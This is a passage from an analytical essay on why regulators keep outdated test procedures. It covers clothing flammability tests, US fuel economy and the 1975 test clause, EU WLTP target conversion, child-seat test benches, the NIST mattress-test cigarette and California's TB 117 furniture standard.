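Parts of the procedure were a clearer case. By 2008 no laboratory could lawfully perform the test as written, because the dry-cleaning step broke environmental rules. It required an open vessel of perchloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer in animals. The prescribed soap and the test chamber with its mechanical timer were no longer sold. CPSC's staff had found in 1982 that electrical timing gave more consistent readings than mechanical timing, and they had stopped using the dry-cleaning step in 1986. A better method for these parts was known, available and cheap, but the old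 one stayed in the Code for more than twenty years.

The 2008 revision allowed electrical timers, replaced hand washing with a machine wash at about 49 °C, moved the dry cleaning into a closed commercial machine, and defined terms that laboratories had interpreted differently. It did not change the angle, the one-second flame or the classes. CPSC predicted that the revision would not affect the standard's effectiveness and would hardly change manufacturers' costs, because laboratories had been working this way for years. The old regulation had allowed this by accepting any alternative procedure as stringent as its own.

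For the new wash, CPSC incorporated an outside document, AATCC 124-2006, from the American Association of Textile Chemists and Colorists. It was the most recent edition, as the staff had agreed it should be. In October 2023, CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2023) replaced it with a laundering procedure dated 2021, which took effect on 22 April 2024, as AATCC reports. By then the 2006 wash had been the legal one for more than fifteen years. The same revision changed the description of the thread that stops the clock. The 2008 text had called for "No. 50" cotton thread, and Eurofins' *CPSC Publishes Final Rule for Flammability of Clothing Textiles 16 CFR 1610* gives the new requirement as three-ply thread of a stated thickness.

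Federal amendments to a test procedure do not change copies of it in other regulations. In March 2024, New York's labour regulations still reproduced the original CS 191-53, seventy-one years after the Commerce Department issued it.

This history weakens the case against incorporation by reference itself. From 1975 to 2008 the Code printed the full test instead of referring to an outside standard, and the test still became obsolete. Any fixed text becomes outdated if changing it takes a rulemaking. A reference may even help, because a standards body drafts the revisions and the agency only has to decide whether to accept them.

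### How old the named editions are

Scribner measured the age of the references in the federal motor vehicle safety standards. He used a NIST database of standards named in regulations and found 257 non-governmental ones in the vehicle rules. Their median edition year was 1980, so half of them were about 38 years old or older when he published the count in January 2018. Three standards bodies had written 95 percent of them, so NHTSA would be dealing with only a handful of organisations under his proposal that Congress should make the agency respond whenever a body revises a standard.

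The count measures age, and an old edition may have nothing wrong with it. A method for measuring the strength of a bolt may need no revision in forty years, and a 1995 edition may differ from the 1980 one only in its layout. Scribner did not compare each of the 257 with its successor to see whether the changes would prevent injuries or lower costs, so we don't know how many were entrenched. The institute he works for also argues for lighter regulation in general. Still, with a median age of 38 years, NHTSA probably had not been routinely reviewing new editions and rejecting them on their merits.

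His main example is headlamps. Adaptive driving beams dim only the part of the light that would dazzle an oncoming driver, and cars in Europe had used them for years. The American lighting rule, Standard 108, relied on decades-old documents and required separate high and low beams. Some engineers and lawyers thought an SAE document on automatic beam switching, J565, allowed the new lamps. NHTSA disagreed because J565 had no performance requirements for the vehicle as a whole. SAE published such requirements in a new document, J3069, in 2016. By January 2018 NHTSA had not proposed a rule.

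A dynamic reference would probably not have helped. J3069 is a separate document from J565, so a rule that followed every new edition of J565 would not have included it. The requirement for separate beams was also an obstacle, whichever edition the rule named. The headlamp case is therefore good evidence of delay at NHTSA but only weak evidence against static references.

Many of OSHA's references date from its first two years, when the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required it to adopt existing national consensus standards and let it do so without the usual rulemaking. Replacing them does take a rulemaking, and OSHA's statute requires more procedure than the ordinary notice-and-comment process. Bremer found that OSHA's rules in the 2012 Code still cited crane standards from the 1960s. She points out that a construction company would be safer with a modern crane than with one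 built to satisfy the rule. The company might not be able to buy the older kind anyway, because manufacturers tend to build to the latest standard.

### When practice moves ahead of the text

Static references haven't kept construction companies using 1960s cranes. Bremer found that agencies often keep such references from freezing practice by tolerating newer editions. When the Coast Guard reviews equipment for approval, it may accept a design that follows a newer standard if the maker shows that the design is at least as effective. OSHA's inspectors can record a departure from an old edition as a "de minimis" violation, one with no direct or immediate bearing on safety or health. Other agencies don't enforce the old edition against a firm that meets an equivalent new one.

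Officials told Bremer that these methods work. Her evidence comes mainly from people who run the agencies and the standards bodies, and a firm's lawyer might be more critical. An employer with a de minimis notice still has a violation on record, even if the equipment the rule requires is no longer sold. Quiet non-enforcement avoids that stigma, but outsiders don't know what the agency will accept. ACUS therefore recommended in 2011 that agencies publish the principles they apply when they tolerate newer editions. It also advised them not to avoid the updating problem by moving a standard into guidance, which is easier to amend but isn't binding.

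Firms can also test to both editions, at a cost that depends on how the editions differ. If the 2015 kettle test consists of the ten old falls plus one from a worktop, every kettle that passes it also passes the 2010 test, so the maker needs only one set of tests. Bremer thinks tolerance is especially justified in such cases. But if the 2015 edition replaces the steel plate with a tiled floor and the push at the rim with a pull on the cord, a kettle could pass the new test and fail the old one. The maker would then have to design for both tests and pay for both, or ignore the new one because the law does not require it.

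Tolerance is also limited, because it lets a firm use a better method without penalty but does not stop other firms from using the old one. The clothing regulation allowed alternatives that were as stringent as the original test, and laboratories used that freedom to replace the soap, the solvent and the timer. They could not use it to make a flammable fabric illegal if it passed the original test. A mill could voluntarily run a stricter vertical test on its cloth, but its competitors could go on selling cloth that passed at 45 degrees.

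To bind everyone, the agency has to amend the rule. The easiest way is a direct final rule, which the agency publishes without a proposal and which takes effect on a set date unless someone files an adverse comment. The Federal Aviation Administration generally allows sixty days for comments and doesn't count frivolous ones as adverse. ACUS recommended direct final rules for uncontroversial updates, and Bremer found that several agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, had used them successfully. But one serious objection can force the agency to go through the full procedure, and OSHA may not be able to use direct final rules.

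ACUS therefore asked Congress to consider a shorter procedure for updating these references. Under it, anyone could petition an agency to adopt a new edition, explaining what had changed and what the change would cost. The agency could then adopt the edition after a single round of public comment if it found the update beneficial and consistent with the rule's purpose. In a few statutes, such as those on toys and all-terrain vehicles, Congress already requires CPSC to respond when a standards body revises its standard.

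A direct final rule works well for a new edition that corrects a drawing or renames a soap, because nobody has a reason to object. If a new edition would take some products off the market, their makers have a reason to file an adverse comment, which would stop the rule.

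## Comparability with past results

Makers object to a new test when it would fail products that the old one passed. They can have a fair complaint even if nobody wanted a stricter law. The argument that such complaints keep old tests in force goes as follows:

1. A pass criterion means something only relative to a test procedure, as the kettle's 50-millilitre limit does.
2. A new procedure gives different readings for the same products.
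3. A regulator who changes the procedure and keeps the number therefore makes the law stricter or looser.
4. Legislators, makers and campaigners settled on the old degree of strictness in a political bargain, and changing it reopens that bargain.
5. Whoever expects to lose from a new bargain will defend the old procedure, and the regulator may decide that better measurement is not worth the fight.

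A regulator that changes the test can also change the limit to match. A crosswalk is a formula or paired data set that translates scores from the old test to the new one. If the translation is good, the limit stays as strict as before and nobody has anything to renegotiate. The argument also weakens if politicians keep reopening the bargain anyway.

American fuel economy law is relevant to both points. It is product regulation rather than safety law, but Congress wrote the comparability requirement into the statute, so it does not have to be inferred from officials' behaviour.

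### Two figures for one car

Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards set a minimum average fuel economy for all the cars that a manufacturer makes in a model year. NHTSA sets the minimum and EPA measures the average. For passenger cars, the U.S. Code's *Calculation of average fuel economy* requires EPA to use the procedures it used for model year 1975 "or procedures that give comparable results". The clause dates from the energy law of December 1975 and weights city driving at 55 percent and highway driving at 45 percent.

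The 1975 procedures consist of two laboratory drives on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run at speed while staying in place. The city drive averages about 21 miles per hour and the highway drive about 48, never going above 60, and the air conditioner stays off. The laboratory collects the exhaust and uses its carbon content to calculate how much fuel the engine burned. A car that gets 40 mpg in the city and 50 on the highway has a combined figure of 44.0, because the calculation averages gallons per mile.

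Buyers see a different figure, because the 1975 clause exempts the window label. EPA has changed how it calculates the label twice. In the mid-1980s it began marking down the laboratory readings by 10 percent for the city and 22 percent for the highway, which would give the same car 36 and 39, or about 37 combined. From model year 2008 it added three drives: one with high speeds and hard acceleration, one in the heat with the air conditioner running, and one in the cold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fuel Economy and Exhaust Emission Test Procedures* still has this five-drive method. A maker can run all five drives, or often just the original two and put the results through an equation. EPA sets the equation's slope and intercept from past five-drive data, according to the Code, so the label already depends on a crosswalk from the 1975 test.

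Consumer Reports' *NHTSA Checks the Box on Its Legal Requirement to Set CAFE Standards* equates a standard of 50.4 mpg for 2031 with about 38 mpg in real driving, which is a quarter less. Some of that difference may come from credits that carmakers can count towards the standard. DieselNet's *USA*, a history of the rules, says the test results were reasonably representative when the standards began.

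### What the 1975 clause explains

The clause covers only passenger cars. EPA may prescribe a different procedure for light trucks, including many sport utility vehicles, but the Code requires the same two drives for them. EPA also used those drives for its greenhouse gas standards under the Clean Air Act, which does not contain the 1975 clause. So the agency kept the old test even where Congress had left it free to choose. One likely reason is that manufacturers put the same engine in cars and trucks, and a single set of tests serves both.

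Fear of reopening the bargain is a less likely reason, because the government has reopened it repeatedly. DieselNet recounts that the 2012 rule would have tightened the greenhouse gas limits by almost 5 percent a year, that a 2020 rule cut this to 1.5 percent, and that new rules in 2021 and 2022 reversed the cut. The 50.4 mpg standard followed. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025) then proposed to rewrite the standards for model years 2022 to 2031. Chemnick (2026), in *Final CAFE redo coming soon*, gives the proposed average as 34.5 mpg. Each time officials set new numbers, they could have set the truck numbers on a more realistic scale.

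The limits have also become harder to compare, although the test has stayed the same. Since model year 2017, the calculation has included credits for efficient air conditioners and for "off-cycle" technology, which saves fuel on the road but not in the two laboratory drives. NHTSA's proposal sets the standards without counting those credits or the fuel economy it assigns to electric cars. Part of the drop from 50.4 to 34.5 may therefore come from the change in what NHTSA counts rather than from a looser requirement for petrol cars.

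Much of the law around the test is changing in 2026. Congress reduced the civil penalty for missing a CAFE standard to zero in July 2025. EPA withdrew its own limits on cars in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). NHTSA's final rule cleared White House review in August, as Chemnick reports. It has probably been published since, because *Government Ditches EV Dreams for Crappier Gas Mileage by 2031* (2026), from PolicyRisk's digest of new regulations, lists a Federal Register document under its title. But the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Manufacturer's Average Fuel Economy*, as it stood in July 2026, still requires EPA to correct fleet averages when a change in procedure would make them not comparable with the 1975 results.

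### Two cars at 42

Suppose the limit is 40 mpg and, for simplicity, applies to each car. A new test gives results 20 percent lower on average, so the regulator lowers the limit to 32. A car that scored 42 on the old test now scores 33.6 and passes. Another car also scored 42, but its result falls by 30 percent, perhaps because its small engine has to work hard at high speed. It now scores 29.4 and fails, although neither car has changed.

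If the regulator lowers the limit to 29.4 so that the failing car passes, a car that failed the old test with a score of 37 would also pass if its reading fell by the usual 20 percent, to 29.6. No single limit keeps every verdict the same, so the regulator has to either take a legal product off the market or allow one that used to be illegal.

Averaging over a fleet reduces this effect. If a maker sells equal numbers of the failing car and another whose reading drops only 10 percent, from 42 to 37.8, its average is about 33 and it meets the translated limit. A maker that sells only the failing car still misses the limit.

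The spread in the readings also makes the new test useful, because it shows that one of the two cars at 42 burns more fuel on the road than its score suggested. If every reading fell by exactly 20 percent, the crosswalk would be perfect, but the new test would rank cars just as the old one did. In general, the more accurate a crosswalk is, the less the regulator learns from the new test. The maker of the failing car can fairly say that the regulator tightened the law on it without a vote, and the regulator can fairly answer that the car never saved the fuel the limit was meant to save.

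### New gasoline, old figures

EPA has had to build a conversion between old and new test results for a much smaller change. Its test gasoline contained no ethanol, while gasoline sold in the US had come to contain about 10 percent. In April 2014 the agency adopted a more typical test fuel. A gallon with ethanol holds less energy, so a car travels less far on it and its official fuel economy figure would fall.

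EPA's *Vehicle Test Procedure Adjustments for Tier 3 Certification Test Fuel* (2020) describes how the agency measured the difference by running eleven vehicles on both fuels. The agency was looking for effects of 1.5 to 2 percent, but its guidance had long allowed two ordinary tests of the same car to differ by 3 percent. It therefore used the same driver and test site, finished each car's runs on one fuel within a working week, and kept the batteries on a charger overnight. Fuel economy was lower on the Tier 3 fuel by 2.29 percent in the city test and 2.98 percent in the highway test.

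The official formula already contained a correction from 1986, when the phase-out of lead changed the test fuel. The correction assumed that a 10 percent drop in the energy in a gallon cuts fuel economy by 6 percent, a sensitivity of 0.6. That removed most of the shift but left the readings on the new fuel about 0.6 percent too low. EPA proposed a sensitivity of 0.81, which made the average difference across ten vehicles almost exactly zero. EPA left out an eleventh vehicle, an Acura that was unexpectedly sensitive to the fuel's octane rating.

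| Vehicle | Official mpg, old fuel | New fuel, before conversion | New fuel, after conversion | Change in official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford F150 | 27.87 | 27.12 | 27.69 | −0.65% |
| Mazda 3 | 43.23 | 42.16 | 43.05 | −0.41% |
| Nissan Altima | 39.26 | 38.51 | 39.32 | +0.16% |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2.4-litre) | 34.37 | 34.00 | 34.72 | +1.02% |

These four vehicles show the same pattern as the two cars at 42, on a small scale. The F150 lost and the Malibu gained. EPA thought a separate factor for each model would be too burdensome, and it expected gains and losses to cancel out because makers comply on a fleet average. A maker that sold only F150s would lose almost 0.2 mpg, which is enough to change its fleet average, since the law rounds that to 0.1 mpg.

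EPA also had to decide what the conversion should hold constant, and it chose the vehicle's efficiency. Cars emitted less carbon dioxide per mile on the new fuel, so EPA proposed multiplying the greenhouse gas readings by 1.0166 to cancel the improvement. Someone concerned with actual tailpipe emissions could reasonably object, and EPA invited comments on switching fuels without that correction. Gray, Berry and colleagues (2020) filed comments, *Vehicle Test Procedure Adjustments for Tier 3 Test Fuel*, on behalf of eleven state corn growers' associations and three allied groups. Most American ethanol comes from corn, so these groups had a stake in the conversion factor.

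The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fuel economy and CO2 emission calculations*, as it stood in August 2026, includes a factor of 0.81 and converts each reading to a "1975 base fuel" with a specified density and energy content. A car built for 2027 therefore gets roughly the official figure it would have had on 1975 gasoline.

The conversion was slow for such a modest result. EPA had expected to have the data by the middle of 2015, but it published its test report in January 2018 and its proposal in May 2020. The Code does not require the new fuel for new testing until model year 2027. The delay probably cost the industry little, since EPA estimated that completing the conversion would save well under $2 million a year.

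Other changes of procedure could be harder to adjust for. EPA can correct a fleet average only if it can predict the direction of the effect and quantify it. EPA is also not allowed to compensate makers when their average falls because a new procedure closes off ways of raising the reading without improving the cars. If a maker had gained 1 mpg by exploiting a loophole in the procedure, it would lose that 1 mpg when EPA closed the loophole.

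### Moving the limit instead

EPA translates new readings back to the old scale, and the law sets no end date for this. For household appliances, Congress instead moved the limit to the new scale. Section 6293(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the Department of Energy, whenever it amends a test procedure, to determine whether the new test changes the measured energy use. If it does, the Department must amend the limit in the same rulemaking. It takes a representative sample of models that only just meet the old limit, runs them through the new test, and adopts the average of their readings as the new limit.

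Suppose three refrigerators just meet a limit of 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and a new test measures them at 530, 550 and 600. The new limit is the average, 560, so the third model exceeds it by 40. The statute still treats that model as compliant because it met the old limit, and does the same for later revisions with the same energy use, so no manufacturer has to withdraw a refrigerator that was legal. But a new company may not sell a refrigerator that also measures 600, even though an established competitor may sell one that uses just as much energy.

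The Department used a crosswalk for central air conditioners made from 2023. The new test makes the indoor fan push against more resistance, as the ducts in a real house do, so a minimum of 15 on the old seasonal rating became 14.3 on the new one. The Department also renamed the rating from SEER to SEER2, which helps buyers avoid comparing the two directly. Such a change requires the Department to test the sample and revise the limit together with the procedure, and makers have to rate their models again. The statute defines the translation as an average, so it doesn't hold for every model, which is presumably why Congress protected existing products.

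Europe attempted a much larger translation when it replaced its old laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which consisted of gentle acceleration and long stretches at constant speed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that by the mid-2010s new cars used roughly 40 percent more fuel on the road than in the test, up from under 10 percent in 2001. That gap goes well beyond Volkswagen's cheating. The new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is longer and faster and has fewer steady stretches. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to practically all new cars a year later.

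The European Commission's Joint Research Centre predicted in a 2017 report, *From NEDC to WLTP*, that carbon dioxide readings under the new test would be 1.1 to 1.4 times the old ones, depending on the type of car. The ratio tended to be higher for cars with low official emissions, but it could fall below 1 for plug-in hybrids with a long electric range. A single conversion factor for all makers would therefore have helped some and hurt others.

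The EU kept its 2020 fleet target of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, which was based on the old test, NEDC. During the changeover to the new test, WLTP, each new car had a figure for both. Makers generally got the NEDC figure from a simulation program that the Joint Research Centre wrote, with a physical test as the fallback. For 2021, Regulation 2019/631 converted each maker's target to WLTP by multiplying it by the ratio of the maker's average WLTP figure to its average NEDC figure in 2020. A maker with an old target of 95 grams whose cars averaged 100 on NEDC and 120 on WLTP would get a new target of 95 × 120/100, or 114 grams.

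This protects a maker whose cars happen to do badly on the new cycle, but it also rewards high readings. A maker that declares 126 instead of 120 gets a target of 119.7. Its later targets become easier too, because they are percentage cuts from the 2021 level. The Commission reported in July 2018 that makers were declaring WLTP values about 4.5 percent above those they had measured, and up to 13 percent above for some cars. The EU then based the conversion on measured values. It also tightened the test conditions, since a maker can raise a measured value too, for example by starting the test with a flat battery.

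The translation was therefore open to manipulation, and it worked as well as it did because officials checked it. For about three years carmakers had two figures for every car, and governments that tax cars by their emissions had to decide when to change scales. Even with a binding limit in force, Europe still replaced a test whose readings were far from real driving. A demand for comparability can delay a new test without blocking it, provided that the law allows the limit to change and the use of two figures has an end date.

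### What a long series is worth

Keeping the old test lets analysts use a series of readings from one procedure to see whether products are improving, a benefit that the argument about bargains leaves out. If a government changes the test in the same year that it raises fuel tax, and average fuel economy goes from 30 mpg to 33, analysts can't easily tell how much of the rise came from better cars. Keeping the 1975 procedures avoids this problem and lets Congress compare the effects of standards that different administrations set decades apart.

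A constant test can still mislead. Suppose that the official figure for carbon dioxide falls from 100 grams to 80 while the gap between laboratory and road grows from 10 percent to 40. Emissions on the road then rise from 110 grams to 112, despite an official improvement of 20 percent. Those gaps are close to the European estimates, but European cars' official emissions fell by more than 20 percent, so their emissions on the road did improve. Long use of one procedure also gives engineers time to learn it, which makes later results less comparable with earlier ones than the unchanged procedure suggests.

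A long series doesn't require every product to keep taking the old test. EPA's annual Automotive Trends Report gives estimated real-world fuel economy for every model year back to 1975, even though the five-drive method is much newer, because the agency converts the older results. Statisticians could also run a sample of each year's products on both tests. EPA needed eleven vehicles to measure the effect of a new fuel. A new driving cycle would need more, because results would vary more, but far fewer than the number of models on sale. Running both tests is easier while the products still exist. Nobody can retest the whole 1975 fleet, but evaluators can sometimes re-score an old AI model.

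Testing a sample of cars on the old test would preserve the trend data, so the data don't justify a compliance rule that holds every passenger car to the 1975 test. Whether the American test is entrenched depends on how much a better one would gain. A better method is already available, because laboratories run the five drives for labels. If Congress allowed its use and NHTSA adjusted the limit to match, average strictness would stay the same, and the gain would come from rewarding cars that save fuel in heat, in cold and at high speed. Officials would need to estimate that fuel saving and compare it with the cost of extra tests for manufacturers that now derive their labels from two drives.

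## Sunk costs in equipment, laboratories and products

A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover. Economists teach that it should not affect later decisions, which should depend only on future costs and benefits. If a laboratory paid $2 million for a rig that pushes kettles over, and nobody would buy the rig second-hand, the money is gone whether the regulator keeps the old test or replaces it.

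Firms still tell regulators how much they have invested in an existing test. This past spending matters because it makes keeping the old test cheaper than switching to a better one, which would require new equipment. Suppose the rigs for an old kettle test and a better one cost the same. A country writing its first kettle rule would pay the same either way and could simply choose the better test. A country whose makers already own the old rigs would have to buy a full set of new ones to switch. Whether this entrenches the old test depends on how big the cost difference is and who has to pay it.

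### Why past spending still weighs on a new rule

The firms that have to re-equip are often not the ones who benefit. The ten kettle makers' new rigs, for example, mostly helped people who would otherwise have been scalded. A new test can also force makers to redesign their products. A maker that has already paid for the moulds and certification of a kettle that passes the old test has to pay for a redesign if the kettle fails the new one, and may lose customers to a competitor whose kettle passes both.

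Regulators also have to count new compliance costs. Under US vehicle safety law, a standard must be practicable, and a presidential order requires agencies to weigh costs against benefits. This calculation includes the price of a new test rig but not the money already spent on the old one. For child car seats, regulators also have a safety reason to consider costs. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023) estimates that a child seat cuts the risk of death for a child aged one to four in a passenger car by 54 percent. If a stricter rule raised prices and some families went without a seat, it could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

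The seat belt anchorage test from the Chrysler case is a current example. In September 2024, NHTSA finally amended the procedure to clarify where the block goes, according to FreightWaves' *OEMs win one in DC*. Truck makers petitioned against the change, pointing out that the testing behind it had used light passenger vehicles, and that trucks come in many configurations and have long lifecycles. In 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the compliance date for vehicles over 10,000 pounds from September 2027 to September 2030, citing possible "re-evaluation costs". Manufacturers would have to prove the strength of their anchorages again, even if it had not changed. NHTSA says the delay would only postpone the costs, though a truck model that goes out of production before 2030 would presumably avoid them.

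Laboratory capacity also limits how quickly a test can change. Suppose makers sell 600 models of a product, each model needs ten runs under a new test, and the laboratories can fit in 500 extra runs a month. Certifying every model would take a year, so a six-month deadline would take half of them off the market, including safe ones. Few laboratories would want to pay for more test rigs, because these would stand idle after the rush.

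Something like this happened with the first American side-impact test for child seats, which NHTSA adopted in June 2022 and planned to make compulsory on 30 June 2025. After makers petitioned, NHTSA (2025) proposed a delay to 5 December 2026. It said that makers had to certify most or all of their products to the new requirements, and that demand for testing limited some makers' access to test facilities. Since this was the first such test, the makers had no old side-impact rigs to protect.

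### The child car-seat bench

US Standard 213 covers child seats in frontal crashes. A technician fastens the child seat to a test bench that represents a car's back seat, and puts a dummy in the child seat. A sled then subjects the bench to a speed change of 48 kilometres per hour (30 miles per hour), as in a severe crash. Instruments measure the forces on the dummy's head and chest, and the head may not move forward beyond a set limit.

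The bench has long resembled the seat of an old car. Jalopnik's *Car Seat Manufacturers Face New Testing Regulations To Keep Kids Safer* describes it as "stuck in the 1970s". Its bottom cushion is 6 inches thick, whereas NHTSA's researchers found an average of 3.5 inches across 43 rear seating positions in 24 vehicles of model year 2010. Its back is about 6 centimetres lower than the average they found. Child seats with their own harness also had to pass with only a lap belt holding them to the bench, although nearly all newer cars have lap-and-shoulder belts in the back. The angle of the bench's back, 20 degrees, does match the average in the 2010 vehicles.

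In 2012, Congress gave NHTSA four years to issue a rule replacing the bench with one that better simulated a modern rear seat. NHTSA proposed a new bench in November 2020 and adopted it in December 2023. It has a 4-inch cushion, a higher back and a lap-and-shoulder belt. Child seats built on or after 5 December 2026 must comply with the new standard, number 213b, and makers may comply earlier. By December 2026, the cars NHTSA measured for the new bench will be about sixteen years old. Jalopnik reports that the side-impact standard now takes effect in the same month.

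The equipment cost very little. NHTSA's estimates in the 2023 rule were as follows.

| Change | Estimated cost or saving |
|---|---|
| New bench | $9,300, once, for each maker that buys or builds one |
| Continued tests with a lap belt only, until 2029 | $5,198,000 a year |
| No more tests of infant carriers with the three-year-old dummy | Saves $717,600 a year |
| No more tests of forward-facing seats with the twelve-month-old dummy | Saves $2,373,600 a year |

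A maker that sells 300,000 child seats would recover the cost of its new test bench by charging about 3 cents more for each. The law does not require the maker to own a bench, because it may certify its seats in other ways or use an independent laboratory. Nearly all the child seats NHTSA tried on the new bench passed, so makers would have to redesign few of them.

The largest cost came from keeping part of the old test. NHTSA had wanted to phase out testing with the lap belt, but two commenters objected that people with older cars would no longer find child seats that fitted those cars. The agency agreed to keep the requirement until September 2029, by which time it expected nearly all rear seats on the road to have lap-and-shoulder belts. The past spending that mattered here was what families had paid for their cars. But NHTSA (2024) soon granted petitions to remove the lap-belt-only installation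 from frontal sled tests. That presumably eliminated most of the $5.2 million a year, and the rule as a whole now probably saves makers money.

Every commenter who addressed the subject supported replacing the old bench, and makers disagreed mostly about details. Graco, a child-seat maker, and the Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association worried that NHTSA's tolerance for foam thickness, half an inch either way, would make results unreliable. The association tested foam between 93 and 112 millimetres thick and reported that thickness changed 15 of 17 dummy measurements by more than 10 percent. NHTSA thought the variation was within the normal range for such tests, but it halved the tolerance because suppliers could easily meet the tighter limit. The association was also willing to buy new equipment before the rule was final, and asked whether it could pay for a mould to produce the foam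 in one piece.

Some makers opposed dropping an older dummy that represents a six-year-old child. Graco, Dorel, Evenflo and the association said that the newer one still had a problem with its chin striking its chest. They may have been objecting to a real defect, or they may have feared that their seats would score worse, and the comments alone aren't enough to tell which. NHTSA replied that seats that passed with the old dummy also passed with the newer one on the new bench, and that makers were already certifying some models with the newer dummy.

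The old bench probably was entrenched, because a better design was available by 2016, when NHTSA published a report on one, and $9,300 is a low price. The benefit of replacing it is uncertain, though. NHTSA said it lacked the data to estimate how many injuries the new bench would prevent, and it expected the rule to save lives only through changes to labels. But the cost of equipment can't explain why the replacement took until 2023, more than seven years after the deadline Congress had set.

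### A cigarette made for the mattress test

Under the federal mattress standard (16 CFR part 1632), a technician tests whether a mattress resists a smouldering cigarette by laying lit cigarettes at set places on its surface and checking the result against pass/fail criteria. The original standard described the cigarette by its physical properties, not by brand, but laboratories knew that the unfiltered Pall Mall Red fitted the description. CPSC explains that the properties were meant to represent that cigarette, which it regarded as the most severe smouldering source.

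CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads Proposed Amendment* reports that in early 2008 R. J. Reynolds told the agency it would convert its Pall Mall Red cigarettes to a fire-safe design, which is more likely to go out when nobody is smoking. CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads SRM 1196a Cigarette* compares the designs by ignition strength, a measure of how likely a cigarette is to stay alight unattended. The old Pall Mall scored between 35 and 95 depending on when it was made, usually near the top of that range. A fire-safe cigarette must score below 25.

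The agency asked NIST to design a cigarette that would let the old test continue. It could have switched to the cigarettes that smokers were now buying, but that would have made the test easier, and a mattress that used to fail might have passed. It could also have started again with a different kind of test. The new cigarette was called Standard Reference Material (SRM) 1196 (Nord, 2011, *Statement of Commissioner Nancy Nord on the Mattress-Flammability Amendment*). NIST put it on sale in September 2010, and the mattress standard has required a NIST cigarette since September 2012. CPSC staff recommended giving the new cigarette about the same ignition strength as the original Pall Mall "to provide for continuity of performance". They said the change would not alter the level of safety or impose a significant cost on makers or testing firms.

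NIST's supply of its first test cigarette later ran out as well. CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Mattresses and Mattress Pads; Amendment* (2021) replaced it with SRM 1196a. The government has now twice manufactured a cigarette for a test because suitable cigarettes were no longer sold in shops.

CPSC preserved the strength of the test more than it preserved any equipment. It wanted results to stay comparable, but NIST could rebuild the original test conditions, so nobody needed a way to convert old results to new ones.

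The reference cigarette is a defensible model of the hazard even though smokers cannot buy it, because testing with a strong cigarette leaves a margin of safety and people still drop other burning things on beds. It also improved the test, since if two packs of Pall Malls can score 35 and 95, two laboratories can reach different verdicts on the same mattress. CPSC's documents describe no better test that was ready in 2008, so the mattress test does not clearly count as entrenched.

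### California's open-flame furniture test

The third case fits the definition of entrenchment much better. A 1972 California law required all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant, and in 1975 the state issued a test, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). Its main requirement was that the foam inside a sofa or chair, tested without its cover, withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Most manufacturers met this by using polyurethane foam treated with flame-retardant chemicals. They sold the same furniture outside California, so the chemicals spread. *Regulatory policy leading to halogenated flame retardants in furniture and baby products*, which an advocacy group distributes, calls TB 117 a "de facto national standard" and cites evidence that the chemicals were detected in furniture and baby products outside the state.

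The California Bureau of Electronic and Appliance Repair, Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2013) sets out the state's own case against its test. In a real fire, the cover fabric ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. In 1985, a National Bureau of Standards study found no significant difference between foam treated to pass TB 117 and untreated foam. Later CPSC research found that lightly treated foam increased the damage a smouldering cigarette did to the cover fabric. The Bureau estimated that furniture fires killed about 50 people a year in California, 44 of them in fires related to smoking. The test therefore focused mainly on a different hazard from the one causing most of the deaths.

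National fire figures also support this conclusion. Upholstered-furniture fires fell by 80 percent across the United States over about two decades, although only California had a mandatory test for home furniture. The spread of treated foam to other states could explain part of the decline, but the Bureau gives several other likely causes, including smoke alarms, child-resistant lighters and cigarettes that go out by themselves.

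A replacement, the voluntary standard ASTM E1353, had existed since the late 1990s. It uses smouldering cigarettes to test furniture materials, and the Bureau reported that 80 to 85 percent of American manufacturers already complied with it. That estimate may be high, because it comes from research and testimony in a document written to justify the change. The equipment was cheap, since a manufacturer might have to spend about $200 on a draught enclosure and would no longer need gas for the open-flame test.

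Associations of furniture manufacturers and retailers, together with foam and textile associations, jointly recommended the ASTM test to the Bureau, and manufacturers said the change would cost them little if they had until July 2014. Flame retardant companies had the most to lose, because the old test had created much of the demand for their products, and their plants and product lines would be worth less without it. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune reported that the largest of these companies had funded Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that campaigned against changes to the California rules. The companies were protecting future sales as much as past investment.

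The old test also had defenders who did not sell the chemicals. The Vinyl Institute (2014), a vinyl industry trade association, attacked California's decision and called its reasons false. A smoulder test does not cover a sofa set alight by a candle or a lighter, so the case for keeping the 12-second flame depends on whether it protected people in such fires. The 1985 study suggests that it gave little protection. The fire scientist Vytenis Babrauskas, quoted in News & Review's *Do flame retardants save lives?*, also said that the small-flame test did not reflect what happens when furniture catches fire.

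The change came when the chemicals became a public issue. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed California Regulations Discourage Use of Flame Retardant Chemicals*, a law firm's bulletin, describes publicity about one of them, chlorinated Tris, in furniture and baby products. Makers began to receive notices that people intended to sue them under Proposition 65, a California law on toxic chemicals, which gave furniture makers their own reason to stop using treated foam. In 2012 the Bureau was told to revise the test so that furniture could be safer without flame retardants, according to Specialty Fabrics Review, and the Governor's Office supported reducing their use. The Bureau proposed the smoulder test, TB 117-2013, in February 2013.

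The California Bureau also made the switch easy. It based the new test on one that most manufacturers already used, exempted seventeen more kinds of baby product, and let shops sell their existing stock with no end date. The test became mandatory on 1 January 2015, six months later than first proposed. Officially, the Bureau justified the change mainly on grounds of fire safety. In its final statement of reasons, it even weakened its claim that the change will benefit health and the environment to a claim that it may. The evidence about fire had been available since 1985, so pressure over chemicals probably prompted the change.

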